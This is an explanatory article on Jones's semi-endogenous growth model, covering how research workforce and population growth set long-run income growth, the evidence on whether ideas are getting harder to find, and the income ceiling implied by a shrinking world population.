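# Jones's semi-endogenous growth model: researchers, population decline and AI

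## How the number of researchers sets long-run growth

The semi-endogenous growth model, which the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones set out in 1995, explains why living standards in rich countries keep rising. In the model, researchers discover ideas, and ideas raise what every worker can produce. Over the long run, income per person grows in proportion to the growth of the research workforce. Researchers can't become a larger share of the population forever, so the research workforce can eventually grow only as fast as the population. Economists call growth "endogenous" when it arises from activity inside a model, such as research, instead of from technical progress that the model takes as given. Jones's model is "semi-endogenous" because research generates growth but population growth determines its long-run rate. The theory has become more relevant because birth rates are below replacement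 level across much of the rich world and AI systems might do the work of researchers.

### Why ideas differ from other goods

In this theory, an idea is a design, method or discovery that any number of people can use at once. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of computers and software. An employer needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but programmers have to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of those workers to use it at the same time. Economists call the computer a rival good and the program a nonrival one.

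When the population grows, a fixed stock of machines is spread over more people, but everyone can still use the same spreadsheet program or drought-resistant strain of rice. Income per person therefore depends on machines per person and on the total stock of ideas, rather than ideas per person.

Nonrivalry also means that a bigger economy can be a more productive one. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte disk drive. The firm can double its output by adding a second factory and a second set of workers, without needing a second design. If it had also doubled the engineering hours and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times as much storage as one factory making the 20-megabyte drive. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the inputs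 more than doubles the output.

### Romer's prediction and the postwar record

Romer assumed that the yearly output of new ideas is proportional to the research workforce multiplied by the existing stock of ideas. An engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer a century ago, on this view, because today's engineer can draw on everything found in between. Divide both sides by the stock of ideas and the consequence is plain:

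growth rate of ideas = constant × researchers

In Romer's model, doubling the number of researchers makes ideas grow twice as fast, permanently. Economists call this a scale effect. Romer measured the research workforce by its human capital, meaning education and training, and argued that a large population alone would not bring fast growth. Romer also held the total supply of human capital constant, and acknowledged that growth without limit followed from the choice of equation and was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". Romer justified the assumption by arguing that recent history gave no sign of research opportunities running out.

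Romer's model has a problem when the workforce grows. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, works through a simplified version in which a fixed share of a growing labour force does research, and finds that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Productivity growth did not rise with the number of researchers after the Second World War. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, counted the scientists and engineers working in research and development. The United States had fewer than 200,000 in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan went from about 120,000 in 1965 to more than 400,000 in 1987, and the numbers in France and Germany also climbed steeply. Jones used total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of combined labour and capital, as a stand-in for ideas. TFP growth drifted down in France and Japan and showed no clear trend in Germany or the United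 States.

Income growth was also steady over a longer period. American GDP per person grew by 1.81 percent a year between 1880 and 1929 and by 1.75 percent a year between 1929 and 1987. An economist in 1929 who extended the trend of the previous half-century would have overestimated GDP per person in 1987 by only about 5 percent.

These averages are imprecise. Jones's 95 percent confidence interval for the change in growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. But under the scale effect, a roughly fivefold increase in researchers should have raised growth from about 2 percent a year to about 10, a far larger rise than that interval allows. Some other force would have had to offset almost all of that increase, and its effect would have had to grow exponentially. The prediction fits the more distant past better. Michael Kremer found it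 consistent with evidence reaching back to one million BC, though Jones notes that this evidence also fits the semi-endogenous model.

Three months after the time-series paper, Jones published a fix in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, a list of papers with abstracts, he describes it as a modified version of Romer's model that agrees with the postwar evidence. Research by people still generates growth, but the long-run rate now depends on things economists usually take as given, including population growth.

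### The model and its long-run growth rate

The 2021 version of the model has four parts. Output comes from production workers using the stock of ideas, A:

output = A^σ × production workers

The exponent σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. If σ is 1, a doubling of A doubles what each worker makes. The second equation, the idea production function, governs how fast ideas accumulate when research effort is R (the constant of proportionality is left out):

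growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ captures how much a larger workforce adds at one moment. With λ equal to 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast; with λ below 1, some of them duplicate one another's work. The parameter β captures how quickly proportional improvements get harder to find. If β is 3, then after A has doubled, the same research team achieves only one eighth of its former growth rate. Setting β to zero and λ to 1 brings back Romer's equation. (Some papers, including Jones's older ones, write φ for 1 − β.)

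In the model, a fixed share of the population, s, does research and everyone else produces goods. The population grows at a constant rate n.

Output per person is then (1 − s) × A^σ. Since s does not change, income per person grows σ times as fast as A, and it remains only to find the growth rate of A on a balanced growth path, a state in which every quantity grows at a constant rate. Written as a fraction, the idea production function is

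growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

On a balanced growth path the left side is constant, so the fraction on the right must be constant as well. A fraction stays constant only when its top and bottom grow at the same percentage rate. Researchers are a fixed share of the population, so R grows at n and R^λ grows at λn. The bottom, A^β, grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

β × growth rate of A = λn, so growth rate of A = λn/β

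Multiplying by σ turns this into the growth of income per person:

long-run growth of income per person = (λσ/β) × n = γn

When research effort rises by 1 percent, income per person eventually rises by γ percent, where γ is the degree of increasing returns.

The economy also moves towards this path if it starts somewhere else. If R^λ is growing faster than A^β, the fraction rises and ideas accumulate faster, which speeds up the growth of A^β until it matches that of R^λ. If R^λ is growing more slowly, the fraction falls and ideas accumulate more slowly until the two growth rates match. This adjustment requires β to be above zero. If β is zero, A^β is constant, and a growing research workforce makes growth accelerate indefinitely.

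If σ = 1, λ = 1 and β = 3, then γ is one third, the value Jones uses as a benchmark. Suppose the population, and with it the number of researchers, grows by 1 percent a year. A³ must then grow at the same rate, so A and income per person grow by about 0.33 percent a year. At that rate, income per person takes about two centuries to double. Each doubling of the population, which takes about 70 years, raises income per person by about 26 percent, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. If the population stopped growing, a constant number of researchers would keep finding ideas, but income would grow at an ever slower percentage rate.

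In the 1990s several economists, including Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, disputed that long-run growth depends on population growth. They suggested that a larger population supports proportionally more kinds of product, so the number of researchers working on each product stays the same however large the economy becomes. Romer's equation can then hold within every product line, and growth can be steady with a constant population. Jones objected that this works only if the proportion is exact. If the number of products grows more slowly than the population, research per product rises and growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If it grows faster, research per product falls, and long-run growth is again proportional to population growth.

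### Level effects and growth effects

In the model, long-run growth depends only on n and the three parameters in γ, so a government can't change it by raising the research share s, for example by subsidising research. The share does affect the level of income. Along a balanced growth path, income per person is proportional to R^γ, so a country that permanently doubles its research share ends up 2^(1/3) times as rich as it would have been, or again about 26 percent richer. This figure leaves out the lost output of workers who move from production into research, but they are few, since Jones estimates that only one or two people in every thousand worldwide do research.

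In the example, with growth at 0.33 percent before the change, the doubling plays out as follows.

| Years after the research share doubles | Annual growth of income per person | Income compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | the same |
| 25 | 0.55% | 7% higher |
| 50 | 0.48% | 12% higher |
| 100 | 0.41% | 18% higher |
| 200 | 0.36% | 23% higher |
| Long run | 0.33% | 26% higher |

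Growth doubles at once and then falls back to its original rate, but the gain in income is permanent. Economists call this a level effect. In this model, a change in the research share never has a growth effect, meaning a permanent increase in the growth rate.

Jones gives a formula for how long the sinking back takes. Let g₀ be the growth rate of ideas at the start and g* its long-run rate. The number of years until growth has moved halfway from the first to the second is

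half-life = (1 / (β × g*)) × ln((g₀ + g*) / g₀)

With β = 3, a starting growth rate of 2 percent and a long-run rate of 1 percent, the first factor is 1/0.03, or about 33 years, and the logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. The half-life is therefore about 14 years. In the table, growth takes about 41 years to go halfway with the same β, because β × g* equals λ times the growth rate of research effort. A long-run rate of 1 percent requires the number of researchers to grow by 3 percent a year, while in the table it grows by 1 percent. A one-off increase in the research workforce therefore raises growth for longer when that workforce is expanding more slowly.

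This slow adjustment is how the model explains why the American economy has grown by about 2 percent a year rather than a third of 1 percent. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, concluded from rising education and research intensity that the United States was far from its long-run path. Jones's 2021 survey gives a rough breakdown of the 2 percent for the decades since 1950. A rising research share contributed about 0.7 percentage points, better education 0.5, better allocation of talent and other resources 0.3, a larger share of people in work 0.2, and population growth the remaining 0.3. Jones describes the allocation figure as a very uncertain guess, and the split between research share and population depends on the chosen γ. Even with considerable error in either, a series of level effects can look like steady growth for half a century, but neither schooling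 nor the research share can rise forever.

### Whose population counts

Ideas cross borders, so n in the formula is the population growth rate of all the countries producing ideas that others take up, not of any one country. As Jones remarks, Luxembourg and Singapore don't grow only by the inventions of their own researchers, and neither do Kenya, Japan and France. In Jones's summary of the 2002 paper, worldwide discovery drives long-run growth, but population growth in the idea-producing countries explains only 10 to 20 percent of American growth between 1950 and 1993.

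A country with a shrinking population can therefore keep getting richer while the rest of the research world expands, so comparing population growth with income growth country by country is a poor test of the theory. The same objection does not undo Jones's evidence against Romer's model, although he gathered it one country at a time. Research employment rose in all four countries, so any weighted sum of their research employment also rose, yet productivity growth accelerated in none of them.

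### Why assume exponential population growth

A model with endless exponential growth needs a linear equation, in which some quantity grows in proportion to its own size. In Romer's model, that quantity is ideas. In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, it is people's skills, which would allow ever better researchers to stand in for ever more of them. Jones finds essentially no evidence for Lucas's version. If each year of schooling raises a researcher's productivity by 5 percent, giving everyone 20 years of schooling raises researchers' productivity only once, by a fixed factor. For skills to grow exponentially, a child whose parents are twice as skilled would have to learn twice as much per hour at school.

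Critics can make the same complaint about Jones's own model, because its equation for population is linear. Jones has two replies. First, population growth is a historical fact, so a theory may take it as given and ask what follows for income. Second, people reproduce in proportion to their number, just as one cell becomes two and two become four, while no comparable process makes ideas or skills multiply this way.

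The second reply supports the form of the equation better than it supports the value of n. If people reproduce in proportion to their numbers, population changes exponentially, but n can be positive or negative. When women have fewer than about two children each on average, n is negative and the population shrinks exponentially.

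## Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

Long-run growth depends on population growth in Jones's model only because β is above zero. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep incomes growing at a steady rate indefinitely. Economists have good evidence that β is above zero, but their estimates of it vary widely, and two recent studies suggest that the usual figure for the whole economy is too high.

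### Comparing research effort with results

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested the hypothesis that β is zero, which implies that productivity grows faster whenever research effort rises. They compared research effort with productivity growth in the American economy since the 1930s, and in individual technologies, including computer chips, crops and treatments for cancer and heart disease. They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of such workers the money could hire.

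Computer chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown about 35 percent a year, a pattern known as Moore's law. Over the same period, chip companies such as Intel and Samsung raised their research effort 18-fold, but the growth rate of chip density hardly changed. If β were zero and λ were 1, that growth rate should also have risen 18-fold.

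Counting doublings gives an estimate of β. When growth is steady and λ is 1, β is the number of times research effort has to double for each doubling of the technology. An 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about 20 times in 40 years, and four divided by 20 gives a β of about 0.2, the value Jones reports. The same method gives about 3 for the whole economy, where TFP growth has been flat or falling while research effort has climbed, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

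| Technology | β | Research effort needed for the same growth rate after one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| Whole US economy | 3 | 8 times as much |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 64 to 128 times as much |

Chip research became harder despite the low figure for chips. Each doubling of density required only about 15 percent more research than the last, but there were so many doublings that the research needed for each one rose 18-fold.

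The economy-wide β of 3 assumes that λ is 1. If researchers duplicate one another's work and λ is only 0.5, the same data give a β of 1.5. Long-run growth does not change, because it depends on the ratio of λ to β, which is one third in both cases.

Some economists object to using growth rates to test whether ideas are getting harder to find. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. Because the yearly gain stayed the same while yields rose, growth slowed from 1.5 percent a year to 1 percent. Bloom and his co-authors would conclude that ideas were getting harder to find. The critics would say that nothing had become harder, because the same amount of research produced the same gain every year.

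In Jones's notation, the corn example has β = 1, since yields rose by half and the growth rate fell by a third. With a β of 1, steady percentage growth still requires an ever larger research workforce, so Romer's result still does not hold under the critics' definition of "harder". But the example casts doubt on the size of the estimates, because the essay's figures imply a β of 1 for corn, while Bloom and his co-authors estimate 6 or 7. Both calculations use corn yields, so the gap must come mainly from differences in the research included and the years covered.

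### Do new products absorb the extra researchers?

The figures for the whole economy are consistent with the product-line theory, in which the number of products grows in proportion to the number of researchers. If both rise tenfold, total research rises tenfold and growth does not increase, even though β is zero within every product line.

Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt argued in 2007 that American data favour the product-line theory over Jones's. In Jones's model, productivity growth should eventually slow if growth in the research workforce slows. Ha and Howitt pointed out that growth in research employment had fallen considerably since the 1950s without a matching fall in productivity growth. Research spending as a share of GDP, which is closer to what matters in the product-line theory, had been much steadier.

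Jones's model allows for delay, but with β at 3, half of a fall in growth from 2 percent to 1 percent should happen within about 14 years. Ha and Howitt's objection therefore has some merit for the second half of the twentieth century. More recent figures fit Jones's model better. American research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 but by 2.1 percent a year between 2003 and 2018, and productivity growth has also been slower since about 2003.

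The best evidence against the product-line theory comes from data on single products. The theory requires β to be zero within each product line, but Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling sharply in almost every product they examined, as well as in data on individual companies. Jones says the study was done partly to test this assumption. A defender of the theory could still argue that "computer chips" covers many product lines, with researchers spreading out across them, but that is harder to argue for soybeans.

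Comparisons between countries are less conclusive. Luintel and Pourpourides (2022), in *New Results and a Model of Scale Effects on Growth*, looked for a link between a country's growth rate and its amount of research, measured by both research workers and capital spending. They found none in 19 OECD countries between 1965 and 2016, but a positive link in 26 emerging economies between 1988 and 2016. They argue that rich countries are near their long-run growth paths, where more research no longer means faster growth, while emerging economies are still approaching theirs.

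The result for rich countries is further evidence against Romer's original model, but both of that model's successors predict the result. It is also somewhat hard to reconcile with Jones's view that the United States is far from its long-run path. Ideas also cross borders, so a country's own research is a poor measure of the research its growth depends on.

### Patents and the ability of researchers

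The estimates of β for the whole economy assume that when productivity growth per researcher falls, researchers are discovering less. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* by separating the step from research to patents from the step from patents to growth. They assembled 45 years of data on patenting by all American firms.

Patents per unit of research input rose over the period. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But the average growth of firms, after allowing for their patents, declined. If this is right, the slowdown in American growth had little to do with the difficulty of inventing things, and estimates of β that attribute the whole slowdown to research are too high. The Asterisk magazine essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* offers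 one possible reason for the slowdown, that ideas have become harder to sell.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas. As Jones notes, most firms never patent anything, and manufacturers hold more than 70 percent of American corporate patents while employing less than a tenth of the workforce. Changes in the law also make a patent from 1980 hard to compare with one from 2020. Firms might have started patenting more trivial inventions, though the 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting either.

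Even taken at face value, these findings don't imply that β is zero. The steady relationship is between the growth of patenting and the growth of productivity. If a firm had a constant research staff and produced the same number of new patents each year, its total stock of patents would grow by a smaller percentage every year. To keep productivity growing steadily through patents, firms would still need more and more patents, and probably more researchers. The study also doesn't affect the estimates for chips and crops, which measure the technology directly.

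Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, use data on earnings in different sectors to estimate that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially. They argue that if the people with the most talent for research tend to become researchers first, each expansion of the research workforce brings in less talented people. Progress per researcher then falls even if ideas are no harder to find than before.

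Effective research effort has grown by less than the number of researchers, which lowers the estimate of β. Ekerdt and Wu also stress that this gap in growth lasts only while research takes up a growing share of the workforce, so economists shouldn't project it into the future. They calculate that correcting for it nearly doubles the long-run income growth that a semi-endogenous model predicts. In Jones's benchmark, a full doubling would raise γ from one third to two thirds and lower β from 3 to 1.5. Growth would still depend on population growth, but each 1% increase in researchers would raise incomes by about twice as much.

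### Why population explains so little of past growth

Jones attributes only 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of annual American growth to population growth, although in his model population growth is the only source of growth in the long run. He calculates the 0.3 by subtraction.

Schooling added about 0.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per person, because Americans gained slightly less than one year of education per decade during the twentieth century and each year of education raises a worker's output by at least 5 percent. The rise in the share of the population in work from about 55 to 62 percent, partly because more women took jobs, added another 0.2 points. Capital grew in line with output and contributed nothing extra. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth.

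Jones attributes 0.3 of the 1.3 points to a better allocation of talent and the remaining 1.0 to new ideas. The figure for talent comes from his work with Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst and Peter Klenow on the decline of discrimination against women and Black Americans in the labour market between 1960 and 2010. Jones then assumes that γ is one third and that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year, so labour force growth accounts for 0.3 of the 1.0 points from new ideas. The other 0.7 must come from a rising share of workers doing research, and that share must have grown by 2 percent a year.

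Every source of growth except population has a ceiling. Improving the allocation of talent, for example, can add nothing more once everyone is in the job that suits them best. Schooling in the United States is already levelling off. The shares of young people who finish high school (about 85 percent) and four-year college (about a third) have barely moved since the 1990s.

Once all these changes end, only the 0.3 percentage points from population growth remain. Jones's model therefore implies that American income growth will fall from 2 percent a year to about 0.3 percent, even if the population keeps growing by 1 percent a year.

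The fall in growth could take a long time, because many people who could become researchers never get the chance. Jones suggests that as China, India and other countries develop, the number of researchers could rise by a factor of three or even seven. With γ at one third, that would eventually make incomes 44 or 91 percent higher. If half of the gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016, and Jean-Felix Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year over the next century. Both changes would raise the level of income without changing its long-run growth rate.

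### How large is γ?

The figure of 0.3 percent depends on γ being one third, which Jones acknowledges the historical accounts can't establish alone. They give only the 1 percent contribution of ideas, which isn't enough to determine both γ and the growth of research effort. Official counts of researchers help, but they probably miss much relevant work, such as the effort of starting a new kind of company.

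Economists who study migration get much higher values of γ. Costas Arkolakis, Sun Kyoung Lee and Michael Peters estimated a γ between 0.7 and 1.3 from European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920. Peters also studied Germans from the east who settled in West Germany after the Second World War. Chance played a large part in where they settled, so he could compare places that received many newcomers with otherwise similar places that received few. He estimated a γ of 0.89.

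Jones suggests that these studies reflect activity moving from one region to another. If a town with many new arrivals attracts a factory that would otherwise have opened in the next county, the town becomes richer at the county's expense. A comparison of the two places counts the whole difference as a benefit of a larger population, although the country has gained much less.

The growth of research effort provides another check on γ. On a balanced growth path, γ equals the growth rate of income due to ideas divided by the growth rate of research effort. If ideas raise income by 1 percent a year, research effort must therefore grow by 1/γ percent a year.

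| γ | Growth of research effort implied by the US accounts | Long-run income growth if population grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.0% | 0.33% |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.89 | 1.1% | 0.89% |
| 1.3 | 0.8% | 1.3% |

Combined research employment in the OECD countries, China and Russia grew by 3.2 percent a year between 1991 and 2003 and by 3.0 percent between 2003 and 2018. Those figures match a γ of one third. A γ of 1.3 would require research effort to have grown more slowly than the American labour force, which is hard to believe. Values in between are easier to defend. If researchers' average ability has fallen as much as Ekerdt and Wu estimate, effective research effort has grown by well under 3 percent a year.

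While the population is growing, the choice of γ determines whether income doubles in about 50 years or in two centuries. If the population stops growing, long-run growth is zero whatever the value of γ.

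## What happens to living standards when population shrinks

In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations estimated an 80 percent probability that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) examined the effects of a lasting population decline in his own model and in Romer's. In both, income per person levels off while the population falls towards zero. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

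### How fast populations might shrink

Demographers measure births by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Without immigration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself, or slightly more where many people die young. In the 2019 United Nations figures that Jones used, the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

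Fertility rates have fallen further since then. The American rate is now about 1.6. In the interview *The economics of the baby bust with Jesús Fernández-Villaverde*, the University of Pennsylvania economist put China's rate slightly above 1, Spain's and Italy's around 1.2 and South Korea's around 0.7. Low fertility has also spread well beyond rich countries. In *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*, Pielke reports Fernández-Villaverde's figure of 1.06 for Colombia.

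The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think the decline will come sooner. They estimate that world fertility is probably below replacement already, and find country-specific downward trends in 219 of the 236 countries they studied, none of them levelling off. Their model puts the peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026).

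Dean Spears and Michael Geruso point out in *After the Spike* (2025) that a low birth rate can empty the planet without falling any further. They calculate that if world fertility settled at the current American rate, the population would peak at 10.2 billion in 2080 and then decline without levelling off.

The important number in Jones's model is η, the yearly rate of population decline. If a generation lasts 30 years, a steady fertility rate of 1.8 shrinks the population by about 0.5 percent a year, a rate of 1.5 by about 1.1 percent, and a rate of 1.2 by about 1.9 percent. Jones's examples use 0.5 and 1 percent. The lower figure is close to the central scenario of Samir KC, a demographer at the research institute IIASA. In that scenario, described in IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), long-run fertility is 1.75 and the population falls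 by 58 percent between 2100 and 2300, or about 0.4 percent a year. But KC's four scenarios for 2300 range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion.

### Why the stock of ideas has a ceiling

Jones simplifies the model by letting everyone produce goods and find ideas at the same time, so research effort shrinks at the same rate as the population. If it starts at R₀, research effort after t years is R₀ × e^(−ηt). Putting this into the idea production function gives

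growth rate of A = R₀^λ × e^(−ληt) × A^(−β)

Now multiply both sides by βA^β. Since A^β grows β times as fast as A, the left side becomes the yearly increase in A^β:

yearly increase in A^β = β × R₀^λ × e^(−ληt)

The stock of ideas has dropped out of the right side, so each year's research adds an amount to A^β that depends only on how many people are alive that year. Adding up (integrating) these amounts from today to year t gives

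A_t^β = A₀^β + (β × R₀^λ / λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))

As t increases, e^(−ληt) shrinks towards zero and A^β approaches a fixed limit.

Suppose, for example, that λ is 1, β is 3, the stock of ideas, A, is growing by 1 percent a year and the population is shrinking by 1 percent a year. Next year's research effort is 99 percent of this year's, the following year's is about 98 percent, and so on, so all future research adds up to only 100 years of work at today's level. Because A is growing by 1 percent a year, A³ is growing by about 3 percent, so each year of research at today's level adds about 3 percent of today's A³. A hundred such years add about 300 percent. A³ therefore ends up about four times as large as today, and A about 4^(1/3), or 1.59, times as large.

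With a constant population, research continues forever and A³ rises by the same amount every year, so income has no ceiling. In the example, income doubles after about 230 years and again about 1,900 years later.

| Years from now | Population, if it shrinks 1% a year | Income per person, shrinking population | Income per person, constant population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 61% | 1.30 | 1.36 |
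| 100 | 37% | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| 200 | 14% | 1.53 | 1.91 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1.58 | 2.52 |
| Long run | approaches zero | 1.59 | no ceiling |

The two paths are hard to tell apart for the first 50 years. Growth slows sharply in both because ideas are getting harder to find and the research workforce has stopped growing. A small but stable population would also avoid the ceiling, since it would keep adding the same amount to A³ every year.

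### How high the ceiling is

The same result can be written in terms of income. If y₀ is income per person today and g is its growth rate, then

income ceiling = y₀ × (1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ)

When g and η are both 1 percent, Jones finds that income ends up 60 to 90 percent above today's level. The lower figure assumes a λ of 1 and a β of 3, as in the example. The higher figure assumes a λ of 0.75, which allows for some duplication of research, and a β of 2. Duplication raises the final income level because losing a researcher then reduces research output by less.

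Income also has a ceiling in Romer's model, where β is zero. The growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so as that number shrinks, growth falls from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, then 0.98 percent, and so on. Income approaches a limit of e, or about 2.7, times today's level.

Income levels off somewhat higher with the estimates of γ from migration studies. It roughly doubles when γ is 0.89 and λ is 1. The table gives the eventual gain in income for different rates of population decline, always starting from growth of 1 percent a year.

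| Assumptions | Population shrinks 0.5% a year | 1% a year | 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1/3, λ = 1 | 91% | 59% | 36% |
| γ = 0.375, λ = 0.75 | 152% | 91% | 53% |
| γ = 0.89, λ = 1 | 185% | 95% | 49% |
| Romer's model (β = 0, λ = 1) | 639% | 172% | 65% |

The choice of model matters a great deal if the population declines slowly. But if fertility settles near 1.2 and the population shrinks by about 2 percent a year, income can never rise by more than about two thirds, even in Romer's model.

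The economy approaches the ceiling over generations. With a 1 percent decline, Jones's formula implies that ideas get halfway to their ceiling in about 50 years when λ is 1, and in about 75 years when λ is 0.75. (The 85 to 133 years that Jones prints for these cases correspond to a population decline of 0.5 percent a year.)

### Why parents might have too few children

Jones then lets people choose the birth rate, which so far has come from outside the model. Each person divides their time between working and raising children, and cares about their own consumption and the number of their descendants. Parents ignore the ideas their children may discover, because almost all of the benefit will go to other families. People therefore have fewer children than the optimum, which Jones takes to be the number they would have if they took those ideas into account.

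To quantify the gap, Jones assumes the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year when parents choose for themselves, in line with recent fertility in Europe, Japan and the United States. He also assumes people spend an eighth of their time raising and educating children. With a γ of 0.375, in the best long-run outcome the population grows by 1.16 percent a year and income per person grows by 0.43 percent. Jones calls this path the Expanding Cosmos.

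To move to that path, people would have to spend 46 percent of their time on children instead of 12.5 percent, and have nearly four times as many births. Existing policies have achieved nothing like this. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that policies to encourage births can have large effects on annual birth figures without much changing how many children women have over their lives. They also found no rebound after the lifetime birth rates of generations of women had fallen to low levels. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small recovery as women who have postponed children have them later, but little more without a large change in society.

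### How delay can make the decline permanent

In Jones's model, the optimal policy can put the economy back on the growing path only if the government adopts it early enough. Once TFP growth has fallen below about 0.1 percent a year, even the optimal policy leads to the Empty Planet.

In the model, an extra child is valuable both to its family and for the ideas it may add. The value of those ideas depends on the percentage they add to what people already know. After centuries of decline, few people remain but their stock of ideas is vast, so one more person can add very little to it in proportion. An ideal government would then want hardly more children than parents already want, and parents want too few to keep the population from shrinking.

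At the threshold of 0.1 percent, optimal population growth is 0.26 percent a year, just enough to stop the growth of ideas from slowing further. Below the threshold, the optimal number of births is too low to prevent that slowdown. As the growth of ideas slows, children's future ideas become worth less, which lowers the optimal number of births again. Optimal population growth turns negative when TFP growth reaches about 0.06 percent, and from then on income rises by only another 31 percent in total.

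In Jones's calibration, if TFP growth starts at 1 percent and the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, the economy takes about 240 years to reach the threshold, by which time the population has fallen by 70 percent. After that, people could still choose to have large families and sustained growth would still be physically possible, but it would no longer be worthwhile by the standard Jones uses.

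That standard is the welfare of a dynasty, meaning a representative person's satisfaction from their own consumption and from the number of their descendants, added up over time. Economists disagree about whether it is the right standard, because the policy under discussion changes who exists. Under Jones's standard, people who are never born matter only as far as their ancestors wanted descendants. A government that also gave direct weight to future generations would want more births. Other growth models, including an earlier one by Jones, can make the optimal birth rate lower than the one parents choose. In *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, Weil (2024) rejects the idea that a stable population is the natural target.

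The trap also depends on how quickly extra consumption is assumed to lose value as people get richer. Jones mostly uses a middle case that simplifies the mathematics. If the value falls somewhat faster and γ stays at 0.375, the Expanding Cosmos disappears, and the best policy leads to the Empty Planet from the start. If γ is 1 instead, both outcomes are possible again. The income ceiling is much more robust than the trap, because it follows from the idea production function and a shrinking population, and doesn't depend on assumptions about welfare.

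### Could something else keep incomes rising?

When a population shrinks, fewer workers share the existing buildings and machines, but capital per worker keeps rising only if the population shrinks faster than capital depreciates. Jones puts population decline at 1 percent a year or less and depreciation at 3 to 5 percent or more, so capital per worker would settle at a constant level, as it would even with a decline of 2 percent. In a 2017 model by Hiroaki Sasaki and Keisuke Hoshida, rising capital per worker is enough to make income grow forever, but they assumed that capital never wears out.

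Land and minerals don't wear out in the same way. Jones asks whether a lone Robinson Crusoe with all the earth's resources would be extremely rich. Crusoe would not be if workers and resources are poor substitutes, because one person can make only limited use of those resources.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, present evidence that seems to contradict Jones more directly. They compared countries between 1950 and 2020 and found that GDP per worker in 2020 was about 26 percent higher where the 1950 birth rate was lower by one birth per 100 people. TFP also grew faster in countries with lower birth rates, and total GDP was no smaller. They also compared 722 local labour markets in the US and found that wages grew faster in places with fewer births. They report that neither better education nor the ordinary gain in capital per worker explains the pattern,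 and argue that a shortage of young workers encourages firms to develop labour-saving technology.

These results are good evidence against the fear that a low birth rate makes a country poor within a few decades. They are weaker evidence about the Empty Planet, because the world's population roughly tripled over the period, so a country with few births could draw on ideas from a growing number of researchers elsewhere. Comparing countries can't show what happens when the number of researchers shrinks everywhere. A labour shortage might lead a larger share of people to do research, which would raise the ceiling, but that share can't exceed 100 percent, so total future research would still be finite.

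Better education has a similar limit. If the number of researchers fell by 1 percent a year, their average ability would have to rise by 1 percent a year forever just to keep research effort constant, and growth would still slow down as it does with a constant population. Schooling raises ability only once, which is also Jones's objection to Lucas's theory of skills.

Untapped talent offers a larger gain. With three to seven times as many researchers, incomes would be 1.44 to 1.91 times as high if the economy had time to reach its long-run path. The gain is a little smaller when the population shrinks by 1 percent a year. Even if all the new researchers started work tomorrow, the ceiling on income in the benchmark case would rise from 1.59 times today's level to 2.15 times with three times as many researchers, or 2.80 times with seven times as many. At that rate of population decline, a tripled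 research workforce would shrink back to its original size in about 110 years, and a sevenfold larger one in about 195 years.

The pool of untapped talent is also shrinking. Much of the talent Jones has in mind is in China and India, and the United Nations projects that China's population will fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that fertility has recently fallen most in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, whose children are the most likely to miss out on research careers.

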